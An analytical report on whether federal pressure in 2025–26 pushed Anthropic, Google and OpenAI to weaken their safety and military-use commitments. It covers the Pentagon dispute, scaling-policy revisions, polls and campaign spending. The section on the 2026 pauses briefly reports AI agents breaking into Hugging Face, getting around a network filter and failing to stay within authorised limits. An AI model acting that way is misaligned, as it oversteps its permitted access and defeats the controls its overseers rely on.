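| Work for the Pentagon at risk in 2026, by Anthropic's estimate: "hundreds of millions" | At least 2% |
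| Government purchases implied by the October 2026 discount: nearly $700 million a year | 7% |
| All revenue at risk in 2026, by Anthropic's estimate: "multiple billions" | At least 22% |

The contract was even smaller relative to the revenue of a larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so $200 million was under a tenth of 1 per cent of that. But for a start-up with revenue of $300 million, $100 million a year would be a third of its revenue, and a threat to withhold it would be hard to resist.

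The two estimates of revenue at risk come from a court declaration by Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao had an interest in a high figure, but he said he had adjusted the larger estimate for how likely each customer was to read the government's orders in the broadest way, so it is closer to an expected loss than to a worst case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who put the loss higher, at tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years, but this is a rough guess by people whose interests are unknown.

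Suppose that, before the dispute, Anthropic's managers had thought there was a one in twenty chance that refusing the Pentagon's terms would cost the company $2 billion in a year. The expected loss would have been $100 million, as much as the contract was worth in an average year. At a one in five chance, it would have been $400 million, twice the contract's ceiling. So even if the managers thought a designation unlikely, the threat of it could have mattered more than the contract.

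Averages also understate the effect of such a threat. A company that can miss a 2 per cent contract every year and still do well may not recover from a single order that cuts it off from its suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have made a supplier of vital chips stop dealing with Anthropic. In the first days nobody could be sure that he lacked the power to do this. Managers responsible for a company's survival will reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid that risk.

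The contract also had written terms. Anthropic knew what it had to give up, could weigh that against the contract's value, and refused. A penalty with no clear trigger is harder to bargain over. A competitor couldn't tell whether Anthropic was being punished for its two limits, its essays, its support for SB 53 or its politics, so to be safe it would have to avoid all of them.

Loosening a weapons filter would be a poor way to avoid such a penalty. It could lead to lost trust, lawsuits and harm, and it would barely reduce the chance of a penalty, since no official had asked for it. Staying silent has far fewer drawbacks. It takes no engineering, changes nothing for customers and removes one of the few things that had visibly angered officials. The developer mainly loses influence over laws it might have wanted, and that loss falls partly on the public. Accepting "any lawful use" is somewhere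 in between, because it reduces the chance of a penalty but can upset staff and customers.

Anthropic's results in 2026 suggest that the threat was easier to survive than it looked in March. According to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported by Quartz, people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, and downloads of Claude rose 51 per cent over the same weekend. A jump over one weekend may not last, and most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, to over 1,000. The more than 500 clients new to that level together spend at least $500 million a year, which is five times what the Pentagon contract would have brought in an average year, although they were already spending some of that money before they reached $1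 million.

This doesn't show that the designation was harmless, because Lin had blocked the broadest measures and better models would have attracted customers anyway. The public also gave the company credit for refusing. A company that gave in quietly could not expect that credit, and neither could the second or third company to refuse. A developer with weaker sales, or without the money for two lawsuits, would be unwise to assume it would do as well.

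### Voters, staff and other governments

Much of the public wanted more caution than the administration offered. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said too fast, and that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The same month, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia found that 82 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans thought the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds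 of voters wanted regulation.

These questions are broad, and someone who wants regulation may be thinking about jobs or a nearby data centre. The answers don't show whether people want a chatbot to refuse to give advice on viruses. But about 8 in 10 adults in the Associated Press poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is a concern about severe risks.

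Some Republican politicians also departed from the administration's position. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both cases.

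Staff had a more direct effect at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from employees. He had given the group the same amount earlier in the year. A developer that loosened its weapons safeguards would have to expect at least as strong a reaction.

Other governments can also impose fines comparable to the federal rewards. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with $9 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $270 million, more than the Pentagon contract's ceiling. California's SB 53 has a much smaller maximum of $1 million per violation, but it also makes broken promises easier to discover, and customers may care more about a broken promise than about the fine.

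Companies and their allies spent heavily to influence these laws. Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules. Its advocacy arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The arm had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that some of its money could not be spent on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million. Meta gave $45 million to one separate group and $65 million to others, according to Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting.

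Both networks concentrated on one race, the June Democratic primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on severe AI risks, ran for Congress. They spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to campaign finance records reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost. For any politician considering a similar law, this was a warning from the industry rather than the White House.

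The victory harmed the industry more than it expected, mobilising supporters of regulation and provoking the revolt at OpenAI. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. NDTV Profit puts the final totals at over $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of the latter had safe seats and no record on AI.

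*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes the November elections as a decisive Democratic victory and a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. It also reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. The election result makes new federal duties more likely, but a bill still needs 60 Senate votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out afterward, and Trump can veto it. Most of developers' legal exposure therefore still comes from US states and the EU.

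## Did developers loosen their safeguards because of federal pressure?

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each weakened a written promise about safety or military use. Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models. No federal official is known to have asked for any of these changes, and competition explains most of them better than federal pressure. The exception is military contracts, where the Pentagon demanded looser terms in writing and mostly got them.

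Developers also added safeguards during the same period, so a list of retreats alone would mislead.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain surveillance | Looser |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Revised its Preparedness Framework and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
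| May 2025 | Anthropic | Switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Stricter |
| 22 September 2025 | Google | Added "harmful manipulation" to the severe risks it tracks | Stricter |
| Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up most of its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but kept two | Looser |
| By early 2026 | Meta, xAI | Had each published a framework on severe risks | Policy in place |
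| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Looser for future models |
| Late February 2026 | xAI, OpenAI | Made new agreements to supply the Pentagon | Wider military use |
| 17 April 2026 | Google | Began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard | Stricter |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Paused some training and testing | Stricter, for a time |

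The entry for Meta and xAI comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR lists twelve developers with such policies. The list shows that Meta and xAI have policies, but not whether either changed its policy to please anyone.

### Four tests of cause

The same four questions apply to each loosening:

- Did it follow a federal act on the same subject?
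- Did the company cite the political climate?
- Did the change match something officials had asked for?
- Would competition alone explain it?

Timing is the weakest of these tests. Federal officials gave a speech or issued an order on AI in almost every month of 2025, so almost any change to a developer's safeguards came soon after one. It is much stronger evidence if the change matches something officials asked for, because a company that wants to please the government will normally do what it asks.

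| Change | Followed a federal act? | Cited the climate? | Matched a request? | Competition enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | Two weeks after Trump's first AI orders, which did not cover military sales | Cited global competition, not domestic politics | Not at the time | Yes |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors | Two months after Vance's Paris speech | No, the clause cites competitors | No | Yes |
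| Anthropic's commitment to pause | On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Military contract terms | Yes | Anthropic cited the Pentagon's demand itself | Yes | Only in part |

### Google's weapons pledge

Google made the pledge in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the Defense Department. It let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). The promise appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) uses screenshots to show that Google removed the passage. Google replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human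 rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google made the change weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. But neither of Trump's January orders on AI dealt with what companies should sell to the military, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not demand "any lawful use" until eleven months later. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, a position Biden's Pentagon could also have endorsed.

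Competition is a simpler explanation. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Google's own promise kept it out of part of that market. A year later, Google (2026) wrote that it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", which is too general to explain why it made the change.

Google kept a policy on severe risks when it dropped the weapons pledge. It issued version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day, according to the list of versions on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. It had removed a limit on its customers while keeping a policy on what its models might enable a criminal to do. By February 2025, Google had given up its promises on weapons and surveillance, the two subjects on which Anthropic would refuse the Pentagon a year later. This change matched what the new administration turned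 out to want, but nothing Google published shows that it was anticipating those wishes.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

In 2025, OpenAI released the second version of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

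If a competitor released a model that gave novices real help with a pathogen and had no filter to stop it, OpenAI's own filter would achieve less, because a determined person could get the same help elsewhere. The filter would still stop people who use only ChatGPT, and it would still matter if OpenAI's model gave better advice. The clause allows for this by requiring a check on overall risk, but OpenAI would carry out that check itself while losing customers to a less careful company. If several developers had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

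The clause is about competitors, and the idea behind it is older than Trump's second term. Anthropic's original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version came out in October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election. It extended this to any competitor about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research institute GovAI.

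Another part of OpenAI's revision fits the politics of 2025 better. Fortune (2025) reports a criticism that the company had made its mandatory testing for disinformation that could undermine democracy optional. Two months earlier, Vance had mocked European rules on "so-called misinformation", and in July the White House told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk guidance. But a company that wanted to stop paying for tests of a vague, disputed harm would have made the same change.

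Google faced the same politicians as OpenAI but added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the White House's instruction to NIST. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google also told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants. Google's expansion makes it harder to argue that federal hostility to work on misinformation forced OpenAI to cut back its own.

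### Military contracts

The case that federal pressure loosened safeguards is much stronger for Anthropic than for Google or OpenAI. Emails and sworn declarations record both the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions and the company's concessions. No one has comparable evidence for the changes at the other two companies.

Other developers reached agreements with the Pentagon soon after Hegseth required "any lawful use" in all AI contracts. According to Fortune (2026), xAI agreed in the week of his ultimatum to Anthropic to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems, where Claude had had no competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement days later. It is unclear whether xAI had any limits to give up, so it may have been willing to sell without loosening any safeguards.

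Competition made the Pentagon's pressure more effective. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official admitted earlier in February that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Every competitor that accepted the Pentagon's terms made Anthropic easier to replace. If a developer disliked the "any lawful use" term but expected its rivals to accept it, refusing would mean losing the business without preventing the use.

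These agreements govern military customers' use of a model, not the safeguards on a developer's public products.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Like other voluntary frameworks, Anthropic's original policy called for stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic also promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if those safeguards were not ready in time, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes that unilateral promise.

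Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, while a competitor with weaker safeguards is a few months behind. Anthropic's staff generally understood the old policy to require protecting such a model's weights from theft by foreign states. Without that protection, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the exception that applied when competitors were careless. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it can go ahead but must publish a Risk Report comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve.

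Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises a delay if every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

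Williams and Freund found that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in operation. It promised to keep its existing filters against chemical and biological weapons, along with the security controls introduced with them. But it weakened its plan for future models. It turned strong protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry, and dropped an earlier warning level for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. These changes would reduce safety later, if a much more capable model arrives and nobody has the protections that the old policy called for.

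### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: uncertainty about how dangerous its models were, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

Quick tests can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, but they don't confirm it either. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter protections because it could not rule out that its model would give serious help with biological weapons. Nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after supporting a large laboratory trial. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. The company had hoped that governments and competitors would be persuaded to act once a model crossed a risk threshold, but its evidence was ambiguous.

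The practical problem was security. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Under a strict reading of the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to stop development for years while its competitors continued.

Of the three companies, only Anthropic itself cited federal politics as a reason for weakening a commitment, and its complaint was that the government had done too little. It had expected its promises to become industry standards and then laws that would bind everyone. Instead, it wrote, safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". A company that makes a commitment because it expects its competitors to be bound by the same rule can change its mind when it learns that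 the rule isn't coming, even if the government never threatens it.

Federal policy contributed to the loosening of safeguards in the sense that Trump revoked the Biden order requiring developers to report their tests and fought the state laws that might have filled the gap. How much this mattered is uncertain, because Biden never required a developer to pause and Congress had shown little sign of requiring one to.

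*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the policy in 2023, led the rewrite. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. He argues that the old policy put staff under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had might force Anthropic to stop work at enormous cost. He does not think this pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

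Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the ultimatum can't have been the origin of the idea. Politics could still have played a part, since Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order and Vance gave his Paris speech that month.

Karnofsky's account also suggests that the federal turn made warnings less useful by exposing the company that gives them to ridicule, even if it suffers no other penalty. He writes that pausing alone and trying to raise the alarm in today's political environment would "simply make us look deluded and over-alarmist", and would encourage competitors. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" four months earlier, and many of his allies would have treated a pause as further proof. Karnofsky does not mention Sacks, though, and he argues that a pause based on ambiguous evidence would have looked like crying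 wolf, which would be a problem under any president.

### The coincidence with Hegseth's ultimatum

Anthropic released the new policy on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Engadget wrote in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* that the two stories together "arguably paint a chilling picture". Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the policy change and the ultimatum were unrelated, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*. A company would deny a link whether or not there was one, so the denial is weak evidence.

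The content of the Responsible Scaling Policy is more persuasive, because it did not include the two limits that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop. Those limits were in the company's acceptable use policy. Amodei refused to drop them two days after the scaling policy's release, and Trump's ban followed a day later. Weakening the scaling policy would have been a poor way to placate the administration, which had not asked for that change and wanted the two limits removed.

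The new policy even conflicted with one federal priority. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the list of dangers the policy covers. It also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment but had not made a formal category. In its July 2025 action plan, the White House had asked for more testing of these same dangers. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to consider such risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. Anthropic was still worried about cyberattacks, and it restricted access to Mythos because of them about six weeks later.

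The ultimatum may still have influenced when Anthropic released the policy. Anthropic could have waited a week to avoid appearing to give way, or may have preferred to publish bad news while reporters were busy with Hegseth. Neither possibility would explain the content of the policy, which had taken a year to write.

### Competition or convenience

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Amodei and Hassabis had recently raised similar concerns, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

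This argument has two easily confused versions. In the first, a careful developer that pauses loses its influence over the technology, and the world becomes less safe because the least careful company sets the pace. In the second, a developer that pauses loses money. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the change in the second way, as part of a trend in which leading developers weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for business customers, so both versions supported the same decision.

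All three of Anthropic's reasons also favoured the cheaper option. That doesn't make them false, and Williams and Freund, who first reacted badly to the new policy, came to think it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. But they also argued that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, whereas Anthropic will attract much less if it admits to high risk in a Risk Report and justifies a release anyway. They added that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, then to be consistent it must campaign harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic had already helped to fund Public First's campaign for stricter rules, so their criticism is that it does too little.

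### Safeguards that became stricter

The best-documented change to developers' severe-risk safeguards in 2025 strengthened them. Anthropic activated its filters against chemical and biological weapons three months after Vance's Paris speech, and some competitors have since adopted similar ones. If federal attacks on AI safety had led developers to weaken such safeguards, the first signs should have appeared in products that year.

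Filters of this kind take a lot of work to run well. Karnofsky describes engineers keeping them fast and inexpensive to run, staff handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and others deciding which customers deserve an exemption. Anthropic also has to make sure that partners who sell Claude on their platforms use the same filters. He doubts that the company would have done all this without a written policy, because each team had other priorities. A developer that wanted to retreat quietly could have neglected any of this work. Anthropic instead published a report explaining how the safeguards worked, and Karnofsky writes that staff who want to change something now point out that they will have to justify it in the next update.

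Google extended its framework again in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, the company now begins assessing some risks before a model reaches the critical level, and has raised its security standard to cover dishonest insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also adds a level for "stealth and situational awareness", roughly a model's ability to hide what it is doing and recognise its circumstances, which is a warning sign for loss of human control.

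State law may have helped keep safeguards in place. California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, under laws modeled on Anthropic's policy and others like it. These developers can still write weak frameworks, but they can no longer drop them when politicians stop asking for them.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it and OpenAI both paused some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more training after an agent got around a network filter, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra,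 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

No official had ordered these pauses, and Trump was telling audiences that he did not want to slow AI down. The companies acted because their own agents had caused or threatened damage, and outsiders would hold them responsible for it. Karnofsky had predicted that a policy like Anthropic's would not make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. He may still be right, since a few weeks is a short pause and the companies were reacting to incidents, not to thresholds they had set in advance. But the pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, though stopping is easier when the danger is obvious and the delay lasts only weeks.

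### What companies said in public

Besides changing its written frameworks, a developer can stop asking for laws or describe the same work in words that officials prefer. Both are cheaper than retraining a model.

OpenAI's public position on regulation moved broadly with the political climate. Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, under Biden. In February 2025, during the Paris summit, he advised Europeans not to regulate more. In September 2026, after the breaches and the administration's turn towards testing, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

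This pattern could mean that OpenAI kept quiet while officials were hostile to regulation and spoke up when it became safe. It could also reflect self-interest throughout, since a licensing agency would have suited an early leader in 2023, and by 2026 a single national law could have spared OpenAI from following different rules in each state. A third explanation is the breaches, which had just shown the company that its own agents could attack someone else's servers.

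Developers' vocabulary is only weak evidence that federal pressure changed their behavior. Four of the twelve frameworks that METR lists have "safety" in their titles, and those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose their titles in 2023, long before the word became a liability in Washington, and Anthropic named a new document its Frontier Safety Roadmap in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. The change is easier to see in Anthropic's arguments for government action. When it announced the roadmap, the company promised to ground them in "national security interests, economic competitiveness, and public trust". The first two are stated goals of the administration. Advocates usually appeal to what their audience values, so this may reflect good lobbying more than fear.

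Little is known about what employees have held back from saying. The 38 staff who supported Anthropic in court warned that punishing the company would discourage open debate, but that was a prediction. Nobody has published an account of a developer dropping a severe-risk safeguard because an official complained. Such an account would be hard to write, because employees who stay silent to protect their employer's contracts have the same reason not to reveal that they did.

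### How to tell pressure from convenience

Private correspondence would be the most useful evidence. The court record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows which term each side proposed and when. Comparable records for Google's weapons pledge or OpenAI's revised framework would show whether anyone in government raised the subject or managers discussed how officials would react.

Dated drafts would also help show whether federal pressure caused a change. If OpenAI's staff had proposed making its disinformation tests voluntary before November 2024, the federal turn could not have caused the proposal. The case that pressure caused it would be much stronger if it first appeared the week after Vance's speech. Companies rarely publish drafts, but they could show them to an outside auditor, and several have now agreed to have an auditor.

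Comparing American developers with foreign ones could help separate the effects of competition and federal pressure, and it wouldn't require anyone's cooperation. METR's list includes Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, all of which compete with American companies but depend less on the Pentagon. Competition is the more likely cause if they weaken their frameworks at about the same rate as American companies, while federal pressure is more likely if only companies with large federal contracts do so. The comparison would be imperfect because some developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse for their own, as Williams and Freund expect.

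Finally, a company should find it easier to restore a commitment it dropped under pressure once that pressure eases, whereas a commitment it dropped for convenience will probably stay dropped. The administration began asking for tests of powerful models in June 2026. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 and still contained an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Five weeks was too short for a fair test, but Anthropic had revised the policy four times since February, so it can make changes quickly when it wants to.
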